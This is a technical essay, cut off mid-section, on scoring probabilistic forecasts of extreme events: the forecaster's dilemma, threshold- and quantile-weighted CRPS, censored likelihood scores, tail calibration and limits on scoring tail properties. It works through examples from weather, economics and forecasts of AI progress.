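Scoring only the extremes means giving outcomes above some threshold a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Dropping the other cases instead of scoring them as zero multiplies every forecaster's average by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. The forecast with the best expected score is then the true distribution with everything below the threshold cut off. If the threshold is 100 incidents, a forecaster who believes there is a 10 percent chance of exceeding it gets the best expected score by claiming to be certain of it.

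Milder weights also distort the forecast. For a yes-or-no event with true probability $b$, and weights $w_1$ if it happens and $w_0$ if it does not, the best report is

$$p^*=\frac{w_1 b}{w_1 b+w_0(1-b)}$$

If an evaluator keeps all the questions but counts the shifts ten times as heavily, a forecaster who believes a shift has a 5 percent chance can expect the best score by reporting 34.5 percent. The weights on action thresholds in Schervish's theorem don't create this incentive, because the evaluator chooses them according to who will use the forecasts and applies them whether or not the shift happens.

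### The extremist in a simulation

Lerch and colleagues use an artificial example to show how wrong the ranking can be. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which a good forecaster can know, and unpredictable noise. The outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, and the noise accounts for two thirds of their variance. The "perfect" forecaster knows the signal and the variance of the noise. The "unconditional" forecaster knows only the long-run distribution of outcomes. The "extremist" knows as much as the perfect forecaster but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The researchers drew 10,000 outcomes and scored the forecasts first on all of them, then only on those above 1.64, the top 5 percent.

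| | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the top 5 percent of outcomes. Luck contributed a good deal to most outcomes in that group. When the outcome is 2, the signal behind it averages 0.67, so on average the perfect forecaster's central estimate is 1.33 too low and the extremist's is 1.17 too high. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes this illusion, in which a calibrated forecaster seems to underestimate extremes when an evaluator sorts the cases by outcome. Sorting by forecast avoids the illusion. When the perfect forecaster's central estimate is 1, for example, the outcomes average 1.

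Lerch and colleagues find that the extremist beats the perfect forecaster on extreme outcomes only if the process is noisy enough. For squared error, noise must make up more than about 61 percent of the variance. Below that level, the extremist's addition of 2.5 is too large, but smaller exaggerations still help. With noise at 10 percent of the variance, for example, adding anything up to about 0.4 to the forecast improves the restricted squared error. The incentive to exaggerate shrinks as events become more predictable and disappears only when there is no noise.

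Evaluators can emphasise the tail and still rank the perfect forecaster first by using the threshold-weighted CRPS, which weights thresholds rather than outcomes.

### US growth and inflation

The same paper tests the effect on real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models that forecast quarterly US economic growth and inflation from the start of 1985 to mid-2011, using only the data available at the time. Two models predict each series from its own past. The other two also use unemployment, interest rates and the other series. Within each pair, one model has fixed parameters, and the other lets both its parameters and the size of the shocks change over time. The extreme cases were quarters with growth below 0.1 percent or inflation above 0.98 percent, about a tenth of the sample in each case. These are the CRPS results for forecasts of the current quarter:

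| Model | Growth, all quarters | Growth, weakest quarters | Inflation, all quarters | Inflation, highest quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own past, fixed | 0.330 | 0.654 | 0.167 | 0.214 |
| Own past, changing | 0.292 | 0.659 | 0.143 | 0.236 |
| Several series, fixed | 0.385 | 0.827 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| Several series, changing | 0.359 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.302 |

Across all quarters, the "own past, changing" model was best for both series. It was also best four quarters ahead and on the logarithmic score. On the extreme quarters, it was never the best. The fixed version was best in all four comparisons for growth (two scores at two horizons). For inflation, the paper's text also describes this version as best, but in its table the fixed model with several series has the lowest score in three of the four comparisons. The ranking probably changed because the fixed models generally gave wider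 ranges, which improve scores in extreme quarters and worsen them in all the others.

On the restricted scores, all four models also appear, absurdly, to forecast high inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

This study is weaker evidence than the simulation, since a tenth of the sample is only about 11 quarters and nobody knows the true model. The gap between 0.654 and 0.659 could easily be due to chance. The study does show that an economist who followed the restricted scores would have rejected the model with the best overall record because of a few quarters. That model was again best in most comparisons under the threshold-weighted CRPS.

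### Record heat and AI weather models

Researchers recently reached opposite conclusions about whether AI weather models can forecast extremes, and the forecaster's dilemma explains much of the disagreement. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, compared three AI models with HRES, the physics-based model of the European weather centre, on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. HRES generally scored better when they computed the squared error only where a record had occurred. With a threshold-weighted squared error that also counts false alarms, the AI models did better at longer lead times, and one of them, Aurora, was generally the best.

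For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES predicted about 152, of which 53 were correct and 99 were false alarms. Aurora predicted only 38, of which 27 were correct and 11 were false alarms. The AI models learned by minimising average error, which favours cautious forecasts near the middle of the range.

The second score isn't neutral either. Biegert and colleagues note that it can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, and they found that the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. Which model is better for heat records therefore depends on the user. HRES catches 26 more records than Aurora but raises 88 more false alarms, which makes it the better choice for anyone with an action threshold below about 23 percent. A city deciding whether to open cooling centres might reasonably prefer HRES. The restricted score also favours HRES, but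 it would do so even if HRES had raised 10,000 false alarms.

### Who predicted it?

After a dramatic event in AI, people look for whoever predicted it and listen more closely to that person's next prediction. This is an informal version of the restricted score, since it considers only events that happened. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) describes a hypothetical financial pundit who keeps saying that something bad is brewing and takes credit for every market fall. The pundit never gives a date, so no quiet month can count as a false alarm. The same is true of the prediction "AI will surprise everyone soon", which also has no date.

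A correct bold forecast can even be a sign that the forecaster is less accurate overall. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, derive this from a formal model and find support for it in two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. According to Lerch and colleagues, forecasters in the survey who did well on the extreme cases tended to do worse overall. NYU Stern's summary, *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, explains that people who overreact to signals make more of the extreme forecasts.

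Suppose 80 of 100 forecasters are careful and 20 overreact. In a year with a crash, 10 percent of the careful forecasters and 50 percent of the overreactors predict it. In a year without one, 1 percent of the careful forecasters and 40 percent of the overreactors still predict a crash. After a crash, 8 careful forecasters and 10 overreactors will have predicted it, so most of those who were right come from the worse group. If crashes happen one year in 20, a careful forecaster's warning is right about a third of the time and an overreactor's about 6 percent of the time.

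### When a surprising success is evidence

A shift that happened is still evidence about which forecaster has the better model, and it would be wrong to ignore it. Suppose one forecaster gave the shift a 20 percent chance and the others gave it 1 percent. By Bayes' rule, its occurrence multiplies the odds that the first forecaster has the better model by the likelihood ratio, 0.20/0.01, or 20.

The reply is correct as long as the same rule applies when the event doesn't happen. The ratio is then 0.80/0.99, or 0.81, so each quiet question costs the bold forecaster about a fifth of the accumulated credit. About 14 quiet questions cancel one success. Over a set of questions, with $p_i$ for the bold forecaster's probabilities and $q_i$ for the cautious one's, the total credit is

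$$\prod_{i:\,y_i=1}\frac{p_i}{q_i}\;\times\prod_{i:\,y_i=0}\frac{1-p_i}{1-q_i}$$

The logarithm of this product is the difference between the two forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so likelihood-ratio credit, when calculated correctly, is a proper score in another form. Leaving out the second product turns it back into the restricted score.

The omission matters a great deal. Compare Forecaster A, who gave 1 percent to each of the 100 questions, with someone who gave 20 percent to each. On the five shifts alone, the ratio is 20 to the fifth power, or 3.2 million to one in favour of the bold forecaster. On all 100 questions, it is about 190 to one in favour of A. Neither is close to the true rate of 5 percent, and B beats them both. (The user with a threshold of 2.5 percent would still lose less by following the bold forecaster, which is a fact about that user's costs rather than about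 who was more accurate.)

The calculation also works for forecasts made in sequence. If one forecaster gave a 20 percent chance of a dramatic AI advance in each of eight years, others gave 1 percent, and the advance came in the eighth year, the likelihood ratio over all eight years is 4.5 in favor of the first forecaster.

Often nobody knows how many forecasts a person made, and we hear about one because it came true. We can still work out what the news is worth. Suppose the person made $n$ independent forecasts of 20 percent about events that others put at 1 percent, and all we learn is that at least one succeeded. The likelihood ratio is

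$$\frac{1-0.8^n}{1-0.99^n}$$

This falls from 20 for a single forecast to 5.4 for 20 forecasts and 1.6 for 100. A success picked out afterwards from a long, unrecorded list of predictions provides almost no evidence.

Even a fair factor of 20 only multiplies the prior odds. If one in 100 people who make such calls has real insight, and the rest flag events that truly have a 1 percent chance, a successful call raises the chance that the person who made it has real insight from 1 percent to 17 percent. That is a good reason to read their next forecast carefully while continuing to read everyone else's.

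### A bet with the credit fixed in advance

A 2021 disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, is a good example of scoring forecasts whether or not the shift happens. They disagreed about how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano recorded his probability as 8 percent and Yudkowsky's as 16 percent, and said in advance how much credit each result would earn. Yudkowsky would earn one bit for a gold medal, a likelihood ratio of 2 (0.16/0.08), and Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit for no gold medal, a ratio of 1.1 (0.92/0.84). AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

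These terms penalized exaggeration. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he wanted more credit for a win. Doubling it from 16 to 32 percent would have doubled the credit for a gold medal from one bit to two, but more than tripled the penalty for no gold medal, from 0.13 to 0.44 bits.

A reader objected that a factor of two was far too large because neither man had thought much about the question, and suggested 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed. The bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, but people wanted to know whose general picture of AI was right, and a larger set of bets would have been better evidence of that. The factor of two is correct for choosing between the two stated probabilities, but it applies to other subjects only to the extent that the same model produced both sets of forecasts. The medal was probably better evidence about AI than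 about either forecaster. Christiano had said in advance that it would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40.

The choice of period can also introduce selection. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of unusually fast progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, while leaders of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Anyone who always predicts fast progress will do well in such a period. The comparison is fair if the dates were set by something other than the progress itself, and Todd's period starts roughly with an article Todd published in March 2025. Starting the period just before a breakthrough, because of the breakthrough, would again select by outcome.

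Critics can make the same mistake in reverse by collecting only a forecaster's failures. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, which argues that Yudkowsky's record is worse than admirers suppose, concedes that how its examples were found affects how much readers should update on them. To judge a forecaster from a list of their worst forecasts, as from a list of their best, readers also need to know how many others there were and how those turned out.

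## Scores and calibration tests for the tail

An evaluator can emphasise large outcomes without running into the forecaster's dilemma by scoring every forecast, whatever happens, and putting extra weight on part of the calculation instead of on the outcome. To see how much difference this makes, suppose two new forecasters, A and B, predict the best AI system's score on a benchmark, out of 100. A spreads all the probability evenly between 10 and 30. B spreads 90 percent evenly between 10 and 30 and the other 10 percent evenly between 30 and 80, in case performance jumps. The actual score is 20 in calm periods and 50 after a jump.

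A's ordinary CRPS is 1.67 in a calm period and 26.67 after a jump, while B's is 2.07 and 22.37. B is 0.40 worse in each calm period and 4.30 better after each jump. If one period in ten brings a jump, A averages 4.17 and B averages 4.10, so B leads by about 2 percent. If jumps come in fewer than about 8.5 percent of periods, A has the better average.

### Weighting thresholds and quantiles

The CRPS adds up Brier scores over every threshold, so the simplest way to emphasise the tail is to make some thresholds count for more:

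$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} w(x)\,\big(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

A threshold here is a level of the outcome, such as a benchmark score of 40, not the probability at which a user acts. The idea of weighting thresholds goes back to Matheson and Winkler (1976), who remarked that an experimenter might raise the weight in regions of particular interest, as quoted in *Weighted scoring rules*, the documentation for the scoringrules software package. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) turned the idea into a method for comparing forecasts in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*. The weighted score stays proper because it is a sum of proper Brier scores with fixed, nonnegative weights.

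Suppose a user cares only about benchmark scores above 40, so the weight is 1 above 40 and 0 below. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts for high-impact weather* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) describes this as censoring. Everything below 40 is moved up to 40, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then the ordinary CRPS is computed. A's whole forecast moves to 40, so A gets a perfect 0 in calm periods and 10 after a jump, the distance from 40 to 50. B gave benchmark scores above 40 an 8 percent chance, and it gets 0.085 in calm periods and 8.69 after a jump. With jumps in a tenth of periods, B's lead grows to about 5 percent.

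That is still a small lead for the only forecaster who allowed for a jump. Even someone who gave a score of 50 its true 10 percent chance, and a score of 20 the remaining 90 percent, would average 0.90, only 10 percent better than A's 1.00. A's errors are at most 10 percentage points at each threshold, and squaring makes them very small, as it does in the Brier score.

Gneiting and Ranjan's other option is to weight quantiles. The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss $L_\tau$ integrated over all quantile levels $\tau$, so an evaluator can put a weight $v(\tau)$ on each level:

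$$\text{qwCRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1 v(\tau)\,L_\tau\big(F^{-1}(\tau),y\big)\,d\tau$$

Here $F^{-1}(\tau)$ is the forecast quantile at level $\tau$. If the weight is 1 above the 90th percentile and 0 below, only the top tenth of each forecast counts. That is the range from 28 to 30 for A and from 30 to 80 for B.

| What counts | A, calm | B, calm | A, jump | B, jump | B's lead with 10% jumps | B leads if jumps exceed |
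|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (ordinary CRPS) | 1.67 | 2.07 | 26.67 | 22.37 | 2% | 8.5% |
| Thresholds above 40 | 0 | 0.085 | 10 | 8.69 | 5% | 6% |
| Quantiles above the 90th percentile | 0.087 | 0.267 | 3.99 | 0.77 | 34% | 5% |

B's lead is much larger on the last score because that score covers only users who act on risks below 10 percent. It weights the top tenth of a forecast's quantiles, and each quantile matters to users with a particular action threshold. The 95th percentile, for example, is the level to prepare for if your threshold is 5 percent, since the chance of anything higher is 5 percent. A and B disagree about whether the chance of a score above 40 is 0 or 8 percent, which matters only to users who act on risks below 10 percent. The threshold-weighted score also includes everyone else, whose losses are the same under both forecasts and shrink B's percentage lead.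 An evaluator can combine the two restrictions by counting only scores above 40 and action thresholds below 10 percent, which gives B a lead of 29 percent. The absolute gap is 0.055, the same as on the threshold-weighted score, but A's average falls from 1.00 to 0.19.

With a cutoff at 40, the threshold-weighted score does not depend on how a forecaster spreads probability below 40. Quantile weighting has no fixed cutoff. If the top tenth of a forecaster's distribution lies between 28 and 30, the quantile-weighted score covers that range, even for a user who worries only about values above 40. Quantile weighting also requires quantiles above the 90th percentile, which many forecasters never state.

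In this example the weighted scores also need less data to tell A and B apart. B's expected lead reaches about twice its standard error after roughly 1,560 independent questions on the ordinary CRPS, 230 when the score is weighted toward thresholds above 40, and 160 when it is weighted toward the top quantiles. Allen (2023) warns in *Weighted scoringRules* that weighted scores can in general be worse than ordinary ones at separating two forecasts. They help here because A and B differ mostly in the tail.

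### Conditional and censored likelihood

The logarithmic score needs a different treatment because it has no thresholds to weight. Multiplying it by a weight on the outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, so Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2011), in *Likelihood-based scoring rules for comparing density forecasts in tails*, propose two alternatives. For outcomes above a level $t$, let $f$ be the forecast density and $P$ the forecast probability of exceeding $t$. The conditional likelihood score is

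$$\text{CoLS}=\begin{cases}-\ln\big(f(y)/P\big) & \text{if } y>t\\ 0 & \text{if } y\le t\end{cases}$$

and the censored likelihood score is

$$\text{CeLS}=\begin{cases}-\ln f(y) & \text{if } y>t\\ -\ln(1-P) & \text{if } y\le t\end{cases}$$

The conditional score divides by $P$, so it depends only on the shape of the forecast above $t$. B spreads the probability above 40 evenly up to 80, so B gets 3.69 after a jump and 0 otherwise. A forecaster who gave the region above 40 an 80 percent chance instead of 8, with the same even spread, would get the same result every time. The conditional score therefore measures how well someone predicts the size of a jump, regardless of how likely they thought it was. It is undefined for A, because A gave the region no probability.

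The censored score adds the ordinary logarithmic score for the forecast of whether the outcome will exceed $t$. B now gets 0.083 in calm periods and 6.21 after a jump, of which 3.69 is for its forecast of the jump's size and 2.53 is for giving a jump only an 8 percent chance. If jumps occur in a tenth of periods, B averages 0.70 and the forecaster who said 80 percent averages 1.84. A gets 0 in calm periods and an infinite penalty after the first jump.

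When the outcome stays below $t$, the censored score does not depend on how far the forecast tail extends. If B spread the same 8 percent between 40 and 100 instead of 40 and 80, its censored score in a calm period would still be 0.083, but its threshold-weighted CRPS would rise from 0.085 to 0.128. Allen, Bhend and colleagues make a similar point about a version of the CRPS that uses only the conditional distribution above the threshold. Even with a Brier score added for the yes-or-no question, that version gives two such forecasts the same score in calm periods. They recommend the threshold-weighted CRPS for extreme weather, partly because it still works when a forecast gives the extreme region no probability.

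That tolerance has both benefits and drawbacks for rare jumps in AI capability. After a jump, A's threshold-weighted score is only 15 percent worse than B's, even though A treated the jump as practically impossible. Choosing between the threshold-weighted and censored likelihood scores is much like choosing between the Brier and logarithmic scores, and the same compromise is available. With a floor under the forecast probabilities, the censored likelihood score gives A a large but finite penalty.

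### Hard cutoffs

A score that counts only thresholds above 40 is proper but not strictly proper. If B leaves its 8 percent above 40 unchanged but moves the other 92 percent to values between 0 and 5, which B knows to be nonsense, its threshold-weighted score stays the same, both in calm periods and after a jump. Honest reporting still earns the best expected score, but some dishonest reports tie with it. The censored likelihood score also allows such ties.

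A user who cares only about the tail may not mind if a score ignores errors elsewhere. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* formalizes this position. It defines a score as strictly locally proper if only forecasts that are correct within the chosen region get the best expected score, and shows how to build such scores by censoring.

The ties matter more when the score also trains a model. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that training may then have many solutions that score equally well, some of them useless below the cutoff. They add the ordinary CRPS to $\gamma$ times the threshold-weighted one, which gives thresholds a weight of 1 below the cutoff and $1+\gamma$ above it. The sum is strictly proper whenever the ordinary CRPS is. With $\gamma=5$, B's lead over A is about 4 percent, and B leads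 if jumps come in more than 7 percent of periods. Another remedy is a smooth weight, such as the normal distribution function Allen suggests, which rises from near 0 to near 1 around a chosen level and never reaches zero.

### Fixing the weight in advance

Suppose jumps turn out to occur in 7 percent of periods. A then scores 2 percent better on the ordinary CRPS, and B scores 2 percent better when the CRPS counts only thresholds above 40. Both scores are proper, so anyone who chooses the score after seeing the results can decide whether A or B wins.

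Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019), in *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, found the same problem in a simulation. One forecaster always issued the long-run distribution, and another knew the current conditions but exaggerated every forecast by half. The second ranked higher until the cutoff passed roughly the 96th percentile of outcomes, and then the first did. Taillardat and colleagues note that the first forecaster could be tempted to publish only the results above that point. The scores there were so close that a statistical test at the 97.5th percentile could not distinguish the two forecasters, so the ranking that favored the first would also have been meaningless.

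Propriety assumes that forecasters know how they will be scored when they make their forecasts. The evaluator should therefore publish the cutoff and the weights before anyone submits a forecast. Taillardat and colleagues cite Gneiting and Ranjan, among others, for the view that this choice must come first and belongs to the users of the forecasts. Leaving it to users is reasonable because they bear the losses. Both conditions matter especially when an AI developer forecasts its own next system's capabilities, because the developer has an interest in a cutoff that makes its past forecasts look good.

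But users often can't supply a weight. Taillardat and colleagues mention a survey in which 81 percent of people who used probabilistic weather information made decisions from experience or rules of thumb rather than by calculating costs and losses. An evaluator who doesn't know the right cutoff can plot the average Brier score at every threshold, or the average pinball loss at every quantile level, as Gneiting and Ranjan suggest. Like a Murphy diagram, the plot lets readers look up the part that applies to them, and there is no single cutoff to manipulate.

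### What scores cannot measure

Better weights cannot solve the whole problem, because no score can assess certain properties of a tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved this in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, first for single-number forecasts and then for full distributions.

If an evaluator asks for the highest possible benchmark score, no scoring method can guarantee that the true maximum is the only report with the best expected score. Suppose the maximum is 30 in calm conditions and 80 after a jump, and a share $\lambda$ of outcomes comes from the jump process. The method would have to give 30 the better expected score when $\lambda$ is 0, and 80 the better one when $\lambda$ is 1. Each report's expected score in the mixture is a weighted average of its expected scores in these two cases, so it changes continuously with $\lambda$, and the two reports must tie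 at some value in between. But the true maximum is 80 whenever $\lambda$ is above 0, so the method would also have to give 80 the better expected score at that value.

The argument applies to any property for which a mixture of two distributions takes the larger of their two values. Another example is the tail index $\gamma$, which measures how slowly the probability of very large outcomes falls. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a large $x$ shrinks roughly like $x^{-1/\gamma}$. Doubling $x$ therefore cuts that chance to about a quarter if the index is 0.5, but only to about half if the index is 1. If a distribution with index 0.5 is mixed with a little of one with index 1, nearly all of the most extreme losses come from the second, so the mixture has an index of 1.

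The variance has no scoring method of its own, but an evaluator can score the mean and the average squared value and calculate the variance from them. But Brehmer and Strokorb show that, under mild conditions, no finite list of scorable numbers is enough to recover the maximum or the tail index.

A full distribution does contain the tail index, so one might hope to score the distribution with a proper score and read off the index afterwards. The second step rules this out too. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $F$ one with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G$ a forecast that mixes a small share of $F$ into the truth. Write $S(P,Q)$ for the expected score of forecast $P$ when outcomes follow $Q$. Then

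$$(1-\lambda)\,S(F_\lambda,G)=S(F_\lambda,F_\lambda)-\lambda S(F_\lambda,F)\le S(G,F_\lambda)-\lambda S(F,F)$$

The inequality uses propriety twice, since $F_\lambda$ is the best forecast when outcomes follow $F_\lambda$, and $F$ is the best when they follow $F$. Expanding $S(G,F_\lambda)$ into its two parts and rearranging gives

$$S(F_\lambda,G)-S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big(S(G,F)-S(F,F)\big)$$

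As $\lambda$ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero, but the error in the forecast's tail index doesn't change. This holds for every proper score with finite expected values, including weighted ones. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) later proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that using several scores together doesn't solve the problem.

In the benchmark example, mixing a 1 percent chance of a score spread evenly between 30 and 80 into A's forecast raises the forecast maximum from 30 to 80 but changes the expected CRPS by only 0.0023. Conversely, if such jumps do happen 1 percent of the time, a forecaster who leaves them out has an expected CRPS only 0.06 percent worse than one who includes them.

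Under a strictly proper score, the true distribution still has the best expected score, and enough data would show that any particular wrong forecast scores worse. But the theorem rules out a guaranteed minimum gap in expected score between the true distribution and forecasts with the wrong tail, so two nearly equal averages are not evidence of similar tails. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives this warning about its own comparison of machine-learning models, and adds that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

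The theorem also doesn't affect most practical questions. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually want the tail index only to estimate something else, such as a high quantile or the expected shortfall, which is the average loss beyond a high quantile. An evaluator can score a quantile with the pinball loss, and can score the expected shortfall jointly with its quantile. For AI forecasts, this is a reason to ask for the chance of more than 1,000 incidents next year, or for the 99th percentile, rather than for the worst that could ever happen.

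A score alone may not show whether a forecast's tail is too light or too heavy. Taillardat and colleagues derived the expected CRPS for a family of heavy-tailed forecasts. In one example calculated from their formula, the true 99th percentile is 5.9. Forecasts that put it at 2.6 and 11.2 both have an expected CRPS of about 0.68, compared with 0.58 for the true distribution. Someone who planned for the forecast 99th percentile would prepare for less than half the true value with the first forecast and almost twice as much as needed with the second.

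### Tail calibration

Allen, Koh and colleagues propose a separate check, tail calibration, which does reveal the direction of the error. It has two parts. The first concerns how often outcomes exceed a high threshold $t$:

$$\text{Occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of outcomes above } t}{\sum_i \big(1-F_i(t)\big)}$$

The denominator is the number of exceedances that the forecasts imply. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts give the tail too little probability, and a ratio below 1 means too much. The second part concerns severity. For each outcome $y_i$ above $t$, the evaluator finds its position within the part of the forecast that lies above $t$:

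$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}$$

If the forecasts describe the size of extreme events correctly, these positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Many positions near 1 mean that the extremes are larger than forecast. A forecaster is tail calibrated if the ratio approaches 1 and the positions become evenly spread as $t$ rises towards the highest possible outcome. In practice, evaluators check a few high thresholds.

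Over 100 periods with 10 jumps, B's probabilities for scores above 40 add up to 8, so its occurrence ratio is 1.25. The excess of 10 jumps over 8 is weak evidence that B's 8 percent is too low, because 10 or more jumps would still happen over a quarter of the time if that probability were right and the periods were independent. A's occurrence ratio is undefined because its denominator is zero. Every jump has a position of 0.25, so the jumps B forecasts are more varied and usually larger than the actual ones.

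Tail calibration requires checking both occurrence and severity. A forecaster who makes every tail probability ten times too high, without changing the shape of the tail, passes the severity check but has an occurrence ratio of 0.1. The severity check uses only the extremes that happened, so relying on it alone would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

Ordinary calibration does not guarantee calibration in the tail. In an example adapted from Allen, Koh and colleagues, outcomes are spread evenly between 20 and 40. A forecaster tosses a coin each time and announces either an even spread from 0 to 40 or an even spread from 20 to 60. Outcomes always fall in the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second, so over many forecasts their positions within the forecast range are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the forecaster passes the standard calibration test perfectly. But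 outcomes exceed 38 only 10 percent of the time, while the first forecast gives this a 5 percent chance and the second 55 percent, for an average of 30 percent. The two forecasts' biases cancel in the middle of the range but not at the top, so the forecaster expects three times as many extremes as occur.

Choosing between real forecasts by their average score can also favour the one with the worse tail. Allen, Koh and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead precipitation forecasts for 112 weather stations in central Europe. They compared two statistical corrections of the same weather model that differed only in the type of distribution they assumed. The logistic version had an average CRPS about 1 percent better than the version with a generalized extreme value distribution, which has a more flexible tail. But above 10 and 15 millimetres, roughly the top 1 percent and top half percent of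 days, the logistic forecasts were badly miscalibrated because their tails were too light. The other forecasts stayed close to calibrated, although formal tests found some faults at particular thresholds.

A forecaster who always gives the long-run distribution passes tail calibration tests, just as they pass ordinary ones. Tail calibration is therefore better for checking forecasts that already score well than for ranking them. It also requires enough extreme outcomes, and raising the threshold $t$ to get closer to the true tail leaves fewer of them.

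### Training for the tail

If standard training produces poor tail forecasts, developers could add tail calibration to the training objective. Wessel and colleagues tried this on three-day-ahead wind speed forecasts at 124 weather stations, using the UK Met Office's global model. They trained on data from April 2019 to December 2020, tested on the following 15 months, and counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5 percent, as extreme.

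They compared a simple statistical model, a neural network and a more flexible generative model. Trained on the ordinary CRPS, all three were miscalibrated for extreme winds, so greater flexibility did not cure the problem. They then retrained the models with an extra penalty. These are the results for the simple model, relative to training on the CRPS alone:

| Penalty added in training | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
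|---|---|---|---|
| Overall miscalibration | 10% worse | 17% better | 0.3% worse |
| Tail miscalibration | 65% better | 187% worse | 4.8% worse |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45% better | 14% worse | 0.1% worse |

The 187 percent increase in overall miscalibration was from a small base, and the retrained forecasts were only slightly too spread out. But the direct penalty also made the threshold-weighted CRPS 1.2 percent worse, so the forecasts became more reliable about extremes but not more accurate. Adding the threshold-weighted CRPS instead achieved about two thirds of the improvement in tail calibration and barely worsened the average score. That looks like the better choice for a developer who needs one model for ordinary and extreme conditions.

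Wessel and colleagues also tried penalising only the severity part of tail miscalibration. The positions of the extremes became more even, but performance on every other measure got much worse because the model was not penalised for getting the frequency of extremes wrong.

Overall calibration and tail calibration conflict when a model can't produce the true distribution, which would satisfy both. In one simulation, Wessel and colleagues blended a forecaster calibrated overall but not in the tail with one calibrated in the tail but not overall. The blend with the best logarithmic score gave the first forecaster 72 percent of the weight and was calibrated neither overall nor in the tail.

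### Scoring the largest observations

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, show how to compare tail indices with proper scores. The evaluator divides each of the largest $k$ observations by the $(k+1)$-th largest and scores only these ratios. Because the method does not score the original data, it does not contradict Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem. For heavy-tailed data, the chance that a ratio exceeds $x$ approaches $x^{-1/\gamma}$ as the sample grows and the cutoff rises, so the evaluator needs only a forecast's tail index $\gamma$ to score it.

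Suppose the five largest losses from AI incidents are 12, 6, 4.5, 3.6 and 3 million dollars. Dividing the first four by the fifth gives ratios of 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.2. With the logarithmic score, a forecast with tail index $\gamma$ averages

$$\ln\gamma+\Big(1+\frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)m$$

where $m$ is the mean logarithm of the ratios, here 0.67. An index of 0.25 gets 1.95 and an index of 1 gets 1.33, so the second forecast is better. The two have very different implications. Among losses above 3 million dollars, the first puts the share above 30 million at 1 in 10,000 and the second at 1 in 10. The best possible score comes from setting $\gamma$ equal to $m$, which is a standard estimate of the tail index known as the Hill estimator. Four ratios are of course far too few for a real comparison.

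The method works because it moves further into the tail as data accumulate. A heavier tail that makes up a small share of the distribution has little influence on a score over all the data. But it produces nearly all of the very largest observations, so the rest of the distribution no longer masks it there. A fixed cutoff, like the one at 40 in the benchmark example, doesn't move further into the tail as data accumulate.

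Its uses are narrow, however. It requires heavy-tailed outcomes, so it may suit financial losses but not benchmark scores that stop at 100 percent. The ranking depends on $k$, and Bladt and Øhlenschlæger advise looking for a range of values over which it stays stable. The score is proper only for the tail index, so it does not penalize a forecaster who gets the index right but is wrong by a factor of ten about how often large losses occur. The theory also assumes that all observations are independent draws from one distribution, and a regime shift breaks that assumption. Even without a shift, the ranking can depend on which cases the evaluator pools. When Bladt and Øhlenschlæger ranked five models of car-insurance injury claims, one way of grouping the policyholders left the ranking unchanged and another changed it.

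## Scoring forecasts separately by regime

An evaluator who suspects that a forecaster does well in calm conditions and badly in unstable ones can score the two groups of forecasts separately, which is called regime-conditional evaluation. In the earlier example of 100 questions with five shifts, Forecaster A always gave a shift a 1 percent chance and Forecaster B always gave it 5 percent. Suppose that 20 of the questions had a visible warning sign when the forecasts were due, such as a developer's announcement of a new kind of model, and that four of the five shifts came from those 20.

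| | Questions | Shifts | A's Brier score | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning sign | 20 | 4 | 0.1961 | 0.1825 |
| No warning sign | 80 | 1 | 0.0124 | 0.0138 |
| All | 100 | 5 | 0.0491 | 0.0475 |

B is better than A when the sign is present and worse when it is absent, but the overall average does not show this. With the earlier precaution, which costs 1 and prevents a loss of 40, a user who follows B when the sign is present and A otherwise takes 20 precautions and misses one shift. The total cost is 60, compared with 100 for following B throughout.

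### What may define a group

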